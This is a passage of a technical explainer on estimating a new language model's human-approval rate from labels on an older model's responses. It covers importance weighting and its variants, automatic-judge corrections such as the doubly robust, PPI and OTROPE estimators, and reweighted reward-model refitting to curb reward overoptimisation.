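Ackermann and colleagues argue that language models always meet the coverage condition. A model's last step, a function called softmax, turns its scores into probabilities above zero, so every model gives every possible text a positive probability.

The weights make the estimator unbiased, but that is of little help with a finite number of labels. Suppose the new model answers in a certain style half the time and the old model did so once in a million responses. Among 10,000 labels, there is a 99% chance that no response has this style, in which case the estimate leaves out half of the new model's output. In the remaining 1% of cases, there is usually one such response, with a weight of 500,000. If raters approve it, it adds 50 to the estimated approval rate, though the true rate can't exceed 1. The two cases average out to the correct contribution of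 0.5, but only over hundreds of rounds of data collection, which no developer runs.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between actions that the old policy rarely takes, which can make the estimate imprecise at the available sample size, and actions that it never takes, a problem that more data can't fix. The distinction makes no practical difference if the old model would need 10³⁴ samples, because nobody could collect that many.

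The softmax argument can also fail outright. Many chatbots use *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95% of the probability. Every other token then has a probability of exactly zero, whatever the softmax assigned to it.

### Making the weights less extreme

Developers can accept some bias in return for steadier weights by replacing w with a function φ(w) that varies less. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that reweighting by φ(w) is the same as reweighting exactly towards a different model, whose probabilities are proportional to π_old · φ(w). After self-normalising, the developer therefore estimates the average rating of this hypothetical in-between model instead of the new model.

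*Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap c with c. The in-between model's probabilities are proportional to the smaller of π_new and c · π_old, so it gives too little probability to the responses whose frequency has risen most. Without self-normalising, clipping can only lower an estimated approval rate, by the contribution of the weight it cuts off. Li gives typical caps of 2 to 10 for whole responses. The documentation also describes *masking*, which drops responses whose weights exceed the cap. Li recommends it when those responses are probably garbage. In evaluation, though, masking removes the only evidence about what the new model does most differently.

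*Flattening* raises every weight to a power η between 0 and 1. The flattened weights correspond to a model between the old and new ones, with probabilities proportional to π_old^(1−η) · π_new^η. This gives the old model at η = 0 and the new one at η = 1. If ln w follows a bell curve with variance s², flattening multiplies that variance by η², so the ESS share becomes exp(−η²s²). With s² = 8, setting η = 0.5 raises the share from 0.03% to 13.5%. Ackermann and colleagues use a much smaller power, 0.001, when they retrain reward models, which would reduce even a weight of e⁸⁰ to 1.08.

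*Mixture ratios* divide the new model's probability by a blend of the two:

π_new / (α · π_old + (1 − α) · π_new)

This weight can never exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α = 0.9. If all the labels come from the old model, the in-between model's probabilities are proportional to a weighted harmonic mean of π_old and π_new, which stays close to whichever is smaller.

The table applies these methods to the three-response example, where the new model's true approval rate is 0.71. The estimates are self-normalised and assume a very large sample.

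| Method | Weights for A, B and C | Estimate | ESS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1, 1, 1 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Full weights | 0.33, 1, 5 | 0.71 | 35% |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.33, 1, 2 | 0.63 | 64% |
| Flattening, η = 0.5 | 0.58, 1, 2.24 | 0.60 | 76% |
| Mixture ratio, α = 0.9 | 0.36, 1, 3.57 | 0.67 | 46% |

The higher the ESS share, the closer the estimate is to the old model's 0.51. With 1,000 labels, none of these changes is worth making, because the full weights have a standard error of only 0.02, while clipping at 2 introduces an error of 0.08 that more labels won't remove. On long responses the full weights may be useless, but the alternatives are also more biased. In the 200-token case with s² = 8, a cap of 10 raises the ESS share from 0.03% to about 7%, but it also lowers the weights of 73% of what the new model writes, so we can learn little about that model from the result.

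A mixture ratio has no such bias if the labels do come from a mixture. Suppose 900 labels concern the old model's responses and 100 concern the new one's. The developer can pool them and weight every response by π_new / (0.9 · π_old + 0.1 · π_new), whichever model wrote it. *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) explains this method, known as the *balance heuristic*, for samples from several versions of a model. The estimate is unbiased, and no weight exceeds 10 because a tenth of the labels concern the new model's responses. The developer needs every response's probability under every model that contributed.

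### Per-token and length-normalised weights

A training update is a sum over tokens, so developers can weight each token's term by its own ratio ρ_t instead of by the product of all the ratios. Shen and colleagues show that this doesn't reweight the data towards any single model, because tokens in the same response get different weights. Suppose the new model starts half its answers with a table, the old one did so 1% of the time, and both continue in the same way after a table's first token. That first token then has a ratio of 50, and every later token has a ratio of 1. The update therefore treats the contents of tables as if tables still made up 1% of answers. Per-token weighting is a reasonable approximation when responses are short and the models are nearly identical, but according to Li its bias can grow with the square of the response's length.

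The method suits evaluation even less, because a person rates the whole response. Multiplying that rating by the ratio for token 50 alone estimates how people would rate text that the old model wrote except for token 50, which the new model chose. Averaging over all positions measures the effect of changing one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, describes a *per-decision* estimator that avoids this flaw by weighting each reward by the product of the ratios up to the moment it arrives, but a rating that arrives at the end must still be weighted by the product of all the ratios.

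*Length-normalised* weights use the geometric mean of the token ratios, w^(1/T). Li's replies of 10 and 100 tokens then both have a weight of 1.1. This flattens the weights by a power that depends on length, so the in-between model is different for each length, and for long responses it is practically the old model. In the 200-token case with a spread of 0.2 per token, the normalised weights typically differ by only 1% or 2%. The ESS share rises from 0.03% to 99.98%, but the estimate is almost exactly the old model's average rating. An ESS computed after altering the weights measures only how even they are. Li uses the geometric mean only as a filter, to discard responses on which the models disagree too much per token without penalising a response just for being long.

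### Errors in the probabilities

All of this assumes that the developer knows the token probabilities exactly, and errors in them compound in the same way as real differences.

One source of error is the *temperature*, a number by which the software divides the network's scores before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.7. Suppose a response consists of 200 such choices, and the developer samples it at 0.7 and plans to keep running the same model at 0.7. The model and temperature stay the same, so every weight should be 1. But if the software reports the old probabilities at temperature 1 and the developer divides by them, the weights average about 2,000. Self-normalising hides this mistake because it divides by the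 sum of the weights, whatever that sum is.

Deliberately changing the temperature greatly reduces the ESS, even when the probabilities are correct. If the labels come from responses sampled at temperature 1 and the product will run at 0.7, the average squared weight in this example is also about 2,000, so the ESS share is 0.05% even though the model is the same. Chatterjee and Diaconis study the equivalent problem in physics, carrying results from one temperature to another. In their standard examples, the required sample size grows exponentially with the number of particles.

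Software matters too, because developers often generate responses with one program and train with another. Li notes that the same network can give different probabilities under different programs or numerical precision. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, also name hardware as a cause and report that the ESS can be smaller than the full sample even when no sample is stale. The effect may be negligible for short replies, but independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token add up to a variance of 1 over 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a model that reasons at length before answering. Two copies of the same model would then have an ESS share of 37%. The safest denominator is the probability that the generating program recorded when it wrote the response, with the actual sampling settings.

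Some commercial interfaces don't reveal the probabilities, so the developer can't compute exact weights. *Reinforcement Learning* mentions that one can estimate an unknown old policy from its logged actions. For text, this would mean training a stand-in model on the old responses and using its probabilities instead. Suppose the stand-in's error in each token's log-probability has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Over 200 tokens, independent errors of this size add 2 to the variance of ln w, as much as the change of model did in the first calculation. More labels would average out the extra noise, but they wouldn't correct the stand-in's errors in the weights' denominators.

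## Combining old labels with an automatic judge

The estimators so far use only the old model's responses. This restriction makes sense in medicine or advertising, where running a new policy means trying it on patients or customers. But as Landesberg and Narayan point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a language model developer can cheaply run the new model on all the old prompts, and only the human judgments of its responses are expensive. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) starts from the same difference in cost.

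The developer therefore has n old responses with human labels and N new ones without, and a proxy judge can score them all.

### The direct method

The simplest approach is to average the judge's scores for the new responses. With ĝ for the judge's score and (x̃, ỹ) for a prompt and the new model's response to it, the *direct method* is

V̂_DM = (1/N) · ( ĝ(x̃₁, ỹ₁) + … + ĝ(x̃_N, ỹ_N) )

The judge can be a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model fitted to the old labels. The method needs no token probabilities, so it works for models behind a commercial interface, and its variance is small because the developer can make N as large as they like. But the estimate is biased by the judge's average error on the new model's responses, and generating more responses doesn't reduce that error. As Dudík and colleagues note, a judge fitted to old labels may be most accurate on responses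 that the new model rarely gives.

Here is the three-response example again, with a judge that doesn't recognise how good C is.

| Response | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Approval rate | Judge's score | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

This judge's average score is close to the true approval rate on the old model's responses (0.54 versus 0.51) but well below it on the new model's responses (0.58 versus 0.71).

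Developers can use the old labels to calibrate the judge, which means replacing each score with the average human rating of the old responses that received it. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.4, and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.675, because three quarters of the old responses with that score are Bs and one quarter are Cs. The new estimate is 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.675 = 0.62, which is better but still too low. Calibration makes the judge right on average for the old model's mixture of Bs and Cs, but the new model has a different mixture.

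Landesberg and Narayan measured how much this matters for real text, using GPT-5 in place of human raters. They calibrated a small judge on responses from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to other models. They found no significant average error for the same model with a different system prompt or for a larger Llama model. But the judge overrated a model instructed to be unhelpful by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. So the direct method can work well between similar models, but you can't tell from the judge's scores when it has stopped working.

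### The doubly robust estimator

The old labels contain information about the judge's errors, and importance weights can carry that information over to the new model. The new model's average rating splits exactly into two parts:

V(π_new) = average of ĝ over new responses + average of (g − ĝ) over new responses

The first part is what the direct method estimates. The second is the correction, which the developer can't compute because nobody has rated the new responses. But it is an average over the new model's responses, so by the derivation for importance sampling it equals the average of w · (g − ĝ) over the *old* model's responses. Putting in the labels r gives the *doubly robust* estimator:

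V̂_DR = (1/N) · Σ ĝ(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · ( rᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ) )

It is right on average if either the judge or the weights are right. The proof, which Bhargava and colleagues give for ranked lists, takes two lines:

- If the judge is right, r − ĝ averages zero for every response, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are, and the first term is V.
- If the weights are right, the average of w · ĝ over old responses equals the average of ĝ over new ones, so the two judge terms cancel and leave the average of w · r, which is V.

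In the example, the weights are 1/3, 1 and 5. The correction is 0.6 · (1/3) · (−0.1) + 0 + 0.1 · 5 · 0.3 = 0.13, which raises the estimate from 0.58 to the correct 0.71.

The judge also reduces the variance, because the weights multiply its errors instead of the full ratings. This works like the baseline β that Jeunen and Gupta subtract from every label, except that each response gets its own baseline. With very many new responses, the variance per label is 0.52, compared with 1.95 for plain weighting. A perfect judge would only lower it to 0.31, because people disagree about whether to approve a given response, and the weights amplify that disagreement too.

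In practice both the judge and the weights are somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues show that the resulting bias is the average, over the new model's responses, of the judge's error times the relative error in the weights. The bias is small as long as neither error is huge. For example, if the judge is off by 0.1 and the weights by 10%, it is at most 0.01. But in the temperature example from the previous section, a mistake in the probabilities made the weights average 2,000 instead of 1. With those weights, a judge that overrates every response by 0.01 would produce a bias of about −20 in an approval rate.

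The theory also requires that the judge was not trained on the labels used to correct it. A judge fitted to those labels will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small. Dudík and colleagues suggest splitting the data, using one part to fit the judge and the other to correct it.

They tested the estimator on nine classification datasets, revealing for each example only whether one randomly chosen class was right. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method was clearly biased, while plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were not. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than plain weighting. Training with it also produced better classifiers. But these datasets have between 4 and 26 classes, and the old policy chose among the classes uniformly, so no weight could exceed 26.

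### Why it often reduces to the direct method

If responses are 800 tokens long, with the same independent spread of 0.2 per token, then s² is 32 and the median weight is exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. With 1,000 labels, there is an even chance that no weight exceeds 8. When none does, the weights average about 0.007 instead of 1.

If the judge overrates every response by 0.2, the correction should be −0.2, but in these samples it is about −0.0014. The developer has paid for 1,000 labels and still gets almost the same estimate as the direct method, with nearly all of its bias. Roughly one dataset in 240 instead contains a response with a weight above 10,000, which alone changes the estimated approval rate by about 2 or more. Dividing by the sum of the weights would stop the correction from vanishing, but the correction would then depend on the few labels with the largest weights.

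Xiang and colleagues prove a general version. If the weights in a sample average at most a, the judge's errors never exceed C, and the direct method is off by b, then the doubly robust estimate is off by at least b − C · a. They checked this in a simulation with numbers in place of text, where they could compute the true weights. When they moved the new policy eight standard deviations from the old one, the average of 1,000 weights was below 0.0006 in 95% of runs. The direct method was off by at least 9.85 in 95% of runs, and the doubly robust estimator was off by 9.88 on average, so the labels made almost no difference. Landesberg and Narayan report the same for real text, where the doubly robust estimator ranked models no more accurately than the direct method.

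### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to avoid extreme weights is to leave them out. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) adds the judge's plain average error on the labelled responses:

V̂_PPI = (1/N) · Σ ĝ(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ ( rᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, yᵢ) )

This is the doubly robust estimator with every weight set to 1. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific datasets where researchers have measured an outcome for only a few cases but have a machine-learning model that predicts it. The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how good the predictions are. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), if the predictions are independent of the labelled data, the only drawback of poor ones is that they don't make the intervals narrower.

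The corrected estimate has a variance of about Var(ĝ)/N + Var(r − ĝ)/n, compared with Var(r)/n for labels alone, where ĝ is the judge's score, r is the human label, and N and n are the numbers of judge scores and labels. If the judge agrees closely with the raters, r − ĝ varies little and a few labels are enough. The correction removes the judge's average error even when they agree less closely.

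All this assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, which for language models means that the same model wrote both sets of responses. If the labelled responses come from an older model, PPI corrects the judge by its average error on those responses. Xiang and colleagues show that the resulting bias is the difference between the judge's average errors on the old and new models. A judge that rates everything 0.1 too high causes no bias, because its error is the same on both models. The judge in the example needs an average correction of −0.03 on the old model but +0.13 on the new one, so PPI lowers the estimate from 0.58 to 0.55, further from the true value of 0.71.

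A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) has a similar problem. It starts from the average human label and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average scores on the two sets. Setting λ = 1 gives PPI, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses λ from the data, so that when both sets come from the same distribution, the result is essentially never worse than either. But when the labels concern the old model, λ = 0 gives the old model's average rating, so the less useful the judge appears, the closer the estimate for the new model gets to the old model's rating.

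### OTROPE: using the judge's errors on similar responses

Xiang and colleagues designed OTROPE (short for Optimal Transport-based Robust Off-Policy Evaluation) to keep the correction but replace the probability-based weights with ones based on how closely the old responses resemble the new ones. The method has five steps:

1. Score every old and new response with the judge. For each old response, subtract the judge's score from the human label to get the judge's error.
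2. Convert each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
3. Measure the distance from every old example to every new one.
4. Choose weights for the old examples, none negative and adding up to 1, so that the weighted old examples match the new ones as closely as possible.
5. Add the weighted sum of the judge's errors to its average score for the new responses.

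The fourth step uses *optimal transport*, which treats the two datasets as piles of earth. Each new response must receive a share 1/N of the earth from the old examples, and moving earth costs its amount times the distance. If Γᵢⱼ is the amount that old example i sends to new response j, the method minimises

Σ Γᵢⱼ · distance(i, j), with each new response receiving 1/N in total

The weight of an old example is the total amount moved from it to the new responses. Because this amount has no limit, the total transport distance is smallest when each new response receives everything from its nearest old example, as Reygner and Touboul (2020) prove in *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion*. An old example's weight is therefore the share of new responses that have it as their nearest neighbour.

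Suppose the embedding is just a response's length. The old examples have 100, 200 and 400 words. The judge overrates answers more as they get longer, so its scores on these examples need corrections of 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The new responses have 180, 350, 420 and 500 words. The first is nearest to the 200-word example and the other three are nearest to the 400-word one, so the old examples get weights of 0, 1/4 and 3/4. The weighted correction is −0.25, whereas PPI would use the unweighted average of −0.13.

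OTROPE uses a smoothed version that matches each new response to several old examples. This makes the weights easier to compute, but too much smoothing blurs the differences between near and distant examples.

The weights always add up to 1, so the correction neither vanishes nor exceeds the judge's largest error on the old data. The drawback is that the method matches every new response to its nearest neighbour, however far away that is. In the length example, the 500-word response gets the correction for 400 words. If the judge is much worse at 500 words, the estimate will be wrong, with no extreme weight to indicate the problem.

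### What has to be true of the judge's errors

OTROPE's main assumption is that the judge's error varies smoothly in the embedding, meaning that the errors on two responses differ by at most a constant L times the distance between their embeddings. The correction for each new response is therefore off by at most L times the distance to the example it came from. The method also requires overlap, but a weaker form than importance sampling does. The old model must have given responses near those of the new one in the embedding, but the text need not match.

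Smoothness is plausible for faults such as a preference for long or flattering answers, since an embedding probably reflects length and tone. It is less plausible for missed factual errors. Two solutions to a math problem may differ only by a minus sign, and their embeddings will be nearly the same. If the judge misses the mistake and raters catch it, the judge's error jumps from zero to a large value over a tiny distance in the embedding space.

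Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth under these assumptions, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. One part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of labels and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. They estimate d at 24 to 29 for their data. With d = 24, halving that part of the error would take about 17 million times as many labels. The method may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

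### Tests on Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In their main test on it, Xiang and colleagues used Koala 13B, a small chatbot, as the old model and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo as the new one. They estimated the new model's win rate against four other chatbots. People had also judged the new models' responses, so the true win rates were known (0.755 for GPT-4 and 0.607 for GPT-3.5 Turbo), but the only human labels the estimators were given were those for Koala.

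The second dataset was RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its old policy was a pool of Llama and Qwen models, and its new policy was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a mixture of Claude's responses and human-written ones.

The judge combined five language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters each. One version took a vote among the models. The other, a *mixture of experts*, used a small network to weight each model's judgment for each comparison. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated win rate for the mixture-of-experts version.

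| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| PPI | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| PPI++ | 0.301 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.116 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, and also when the judges voted. For GPT-4 it was off by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for PPI and the doubly robust estimator. PPI++ did badly on Chatbot Arena, probably because its formula for λ divides by 1 + n/N. With 1,600 labels and only 998 GPT-4 responses, the divisor is 2.6, which pulls the estimate towards Koala's win rate.

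Both parts of the method mattered. On the mixture of Claude and human responses, the combination was off by 0.071, compared with 0.256 for the direct method and 0.258 for the transport weights without a judge. OTROPE also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, used alone as a judge. That comparison is uneven because only OTROPE used human labels to correct its judges.

The results for importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator should be read with more caution. Xiang and colleagues had no token probabilities for these models, so they trained a classifier to tell new responses from old ones and converted its output into density ratios. Errors in those ratios may explain part of the poor results. The results also don't show the collapse described earlier. If the weights had vanished, the importance-sampling estimate for GPT-4 would have been close to 0 and its error close to 0.755,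 but the error was 0.414. True weights between Koala and GPT-4 would probably have been much more extreme and might have given even worse estimates, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The mixture of experts also learned from the old labels used for the corrections, despite the advice to keep training and correction labels separate. The ten repetitions for each Chatbot Arena result drew 1,600 labels from the same 1,615, so the small variation between them is weak evidence of how the method would do on another dataset.

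OTROPE's lead was smaller, or disappeared, in several other settings:

- **A simpler embedding.** With word counts in place of a neural embedding, the doubly robust estimator was better for GPT-4 when the judges voted (0.105 against 0.114). For GPT-3.5 Turbo with the mixture of experts, the two tied at 0.006.
- **Fewer labels.** With 800 labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target and voting judges, the error was 0.083 against 0.091 for the doubly robust estimator. OTROPE's standard deviation was 0.042, much larger than the difference.
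- **A change in spread only.** In a simulation where the new policy's responses varied more or less than the old one's but had the same average, PPI was slightly more accurate.

Coverage was also much worse on RewardBench 2. Xiang and colleagues compared each new example's distance to the nearest old example with its distance to the nearest other new one. On Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2 the nearest old example was nearly six times as far away as the nearest new one, which fits the larger errors there. The Chatbot Arena result may mean that Koala's responses cover GPT-4's well, or that the embedding mostly reflects the topic and barely distinguishes a weak answer from a strong one.

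The number of dimensions made the largest difference. The main tests compressed each embedding to 128 numbers. With 64, OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076 with the mixture of experts and from 0.013 to 0.106 with voting. PPI's error was 0.080 with the mixture of experts and 0.108 with voting. Xiang and colleagues could see that 128 was the better choice because they knew the true win rate, which a developer with only old labels would not know.

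## Retraining the reward model on reweighted comparisons

The estimators so far produce only the new model's average rating, but training needs a score for each response. The same importance weights can be used in fitting the reward model, to make it more accurate on the kinds of responses the new model gives. Whether the weights help depends on why the reward model is inaccurate.

### When more labels don't help

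Suppose answers are 100, 200 or 300 words long and raters like the middle length best, with true scores of 0, 1 and 0 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The old model writes these lengths 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the new model 20%, 30% and 50%. A crude reward model scores each answer as a constant s times its length in hundreds of words, so fitting it means choosing s. The table shows the best s for each model's pairs, given unlimited labels, and how often the fitted reward model agrees with raters when two answers differ in length.

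| Fitted to | s | Agreement on old pairs | Agreement on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's pairs | +0.315 | 63% | 43% |
| New model's pairs | −0.137 | 37% | 57% |

Most of the old model's comparisons are between answers of 100 and 200 words, and the longer answer usually wins, so the fitted reward model gives longer answers higher scores. A policy trained on those scores drifts towards 300 words. If it reaches that length, its average true score is 0, compared with 0.3 for the old model. Collecting more labels on the old model's answers would only make the estimate of 0.315 more precise.

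Weighting the old pairs helps. Responses of 100, 200 and 300 words have weights of 1/3, 1 and 5, so a comparison of 100 with 200 words counts as a third of a comparison and one of 200 with 300 words counts as five. The weighted fit gives −0.137, the same value as fitting to the new model's own pairs would.

Statisticians call this *covariate shift under misspecification*. Covariate shift means that the inputs (here, the responses) change while the way people judge any given input stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches those judgments exactly. The problem arises only when both are present. A reward model with a separate score for each length would learn 0, 1 and 0 from enough old pairs, and the weights would only add noise.

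*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of models, no method beats the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor if the model can represent the truth, however extreme the weights are. If it can't, the weighted fit is the best possible in certain worst cases, but the proof requires a limit on the weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which ignoring a shift that matters causes bias and weighting for one that doesn't matter increases the error.

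Researchers disagree about which case applies to reward models. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern networks are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume the opposite, and their method depends on that assumption.

### Overoptimisation

Researchers noticed the practical symptom long before anyone tried to correct it by reweighting comparisons. It is difficult to measure with human raters, because tracking quality throughout a training run takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels.

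As the policy trained against a small reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-N sampling
- d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. According to these formulas, the entire gain has disappeared by the time the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-N, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using divergences of up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to about 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model.

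Weights address only some of a reward model's errors. If the model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the model's score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike those the reward model trained on. Weights could in principle correct errors on such responses. They can't remove noise in the labels, and they increase its effect by concentrating training on fewer pairs.

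There may also be a limit to what any method can get from a fixed set of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

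σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the developer uses the comparisons, so it covers reweighting too. Even with p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second term's limit by only 10%.

In real text, a label on one response also gives information about similar responses, which the simplified model rules out, so the limit doesn't apply exactly. But the predicted growth with the square root of ln M fitted the experiments well. The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score.

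### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), refits the reward model to the old pairs by minimising

average over old pairs of w(a) · w(b) · ( −ln P(chosen beats rejected) )

If the weights are exact, this equals the average penalty on the new model's own pairs. As the number of labels grows, the reward model's fit therefore approaches the best it can achieve on those pairs.

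With a limited number of pairs n, they prove that the weighted fit's penalty exceeds the best possible one by at most

4W · ℜ + W · C · √( 2 · ln(2/δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest penalty that a single pair can incur, and ℜ (the Rademacher complexity) measures how easily the reward model can fit random labels. Both terms grow in proportion to W. In their main experiments n is 278,496. With C = 3 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds 0.69, the penalty for guessing at random, once W passes about 45. The bound may be pessimistic, but since the weights of whole responses can run into the thousands or far beyond, it offers no assurance about exact weights on real text.

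The weights change with every policy update, so strictly the developer should also refit the reward model after every update. That would take far too long, so OCRM alternates between longer stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, all with a weight of 1.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses, using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
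3. Compute the current policy's probability of each response in the old pairs, and refit the reward model to the same pairs with the new weights.
4. Train the policy for another 100,000 samples against the refitted reward model, and repeat from step 3.

In each new round, the KL penalty measures the distance from the policy at the start of that round instead of from the original model, because the refitted reward model is supposed to be accurate there. The method also starts each round by resetting PPO's running estimate of expected scores and the optimiser's record of past updates.

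Ackermann and colleagues first tried this with exact weights on a toy problem where each "response" is a point in a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse, while OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three rounds. This is good evidence that the idea works when the reward model is clearly too simple and the policies overlap. However, weights don't become as extreme in two dimensions as they do over a hundred tokens.

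### Results on language models

The language model experiments also used a gold reward model, with 8 billion parameters. The policy summarized Reddit posts, and the gold model compared each summary with a reference summary. For the smallest policy, Pythia 1B, the win rate averaged over three random seeds was 62.9% for PPO (standard deviation 2.7 points) and 73.6% for OCRM after three rounds (standard deviation 1.7 points). Both had trained on 300,000 samples. The other rows in the table come from single runs.

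| Task and policy | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Short chatbot answers, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chatbot answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

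(For the 6.9B policy, both columns use GRPO, a related algorithm, in place of PPO.)

OCRM performed best in every row, although the gains on chatbot answers were small. The increase in total training time was also modest, from 549 to 653 minutes with Pythia 1B.

In another check, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model for both labelling the pairs and judging the results. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. This makes it less likely that the gain was a quirk of one gold model. However, no people judged the outputs, and in each experiment the same model labelled the training data and did the final scoring.

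### How much the weights contributed

The gains over PPO look real, but the importance weights probably contributed little to them, because the flattening exponent of 0.001 made the weights almost equal. With the plain ratio, a pair that the new policy is e²⁰ (about 500 million) times as likely to produce as the old one gets a weight of e^0.02, or 1.02. The main runs also replaced the plain ratio with a mixture ratio that can't exceed 10. The published formula applies the exponent to this mixture ratio, so no pair could have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, to about 0.90 for a pair with a log-ratio of −100.

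In the example with three lengths, an exponent of 0.001 would change s from 0.315 to 0.314. The full correction changes it to −0.137.

Ackermann and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It used one random seed.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets only | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved each round, original reward model | 67.5% |
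| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without refitting the reward model gained 7.9 points. Refitting it added another 1.1 or 4.2 points, depending on whether the comparison is with two rounds or three. The standard deviation of the main results across seeds was between 1.7 and 2.9 points, so a difference of 1.1 in one run could easily be due to chance. Ackermann and colleagues note that ProRL, a contemporary method for long reinforcement learning runs, also moves the reference, under the name "reference resets".

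Even those extra points may not come from the weights. Two reward models fitted to the same pairs in different random orders make somewhat different mistakes, so switching between them could keep the policy from further exploiting the first one's errors. Refitting the reward model with every weight set to 1 would separate this effect from that of the weights, but the published ablations don't include such a run.

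The results for other exponents also suggest that the weights mattered little. PPO scored 64.4% in these two-round runs with a variant of Pythia 1B.

| Exponent | Weight for a log-ratio of 20 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.06 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.82 | 72.2% |

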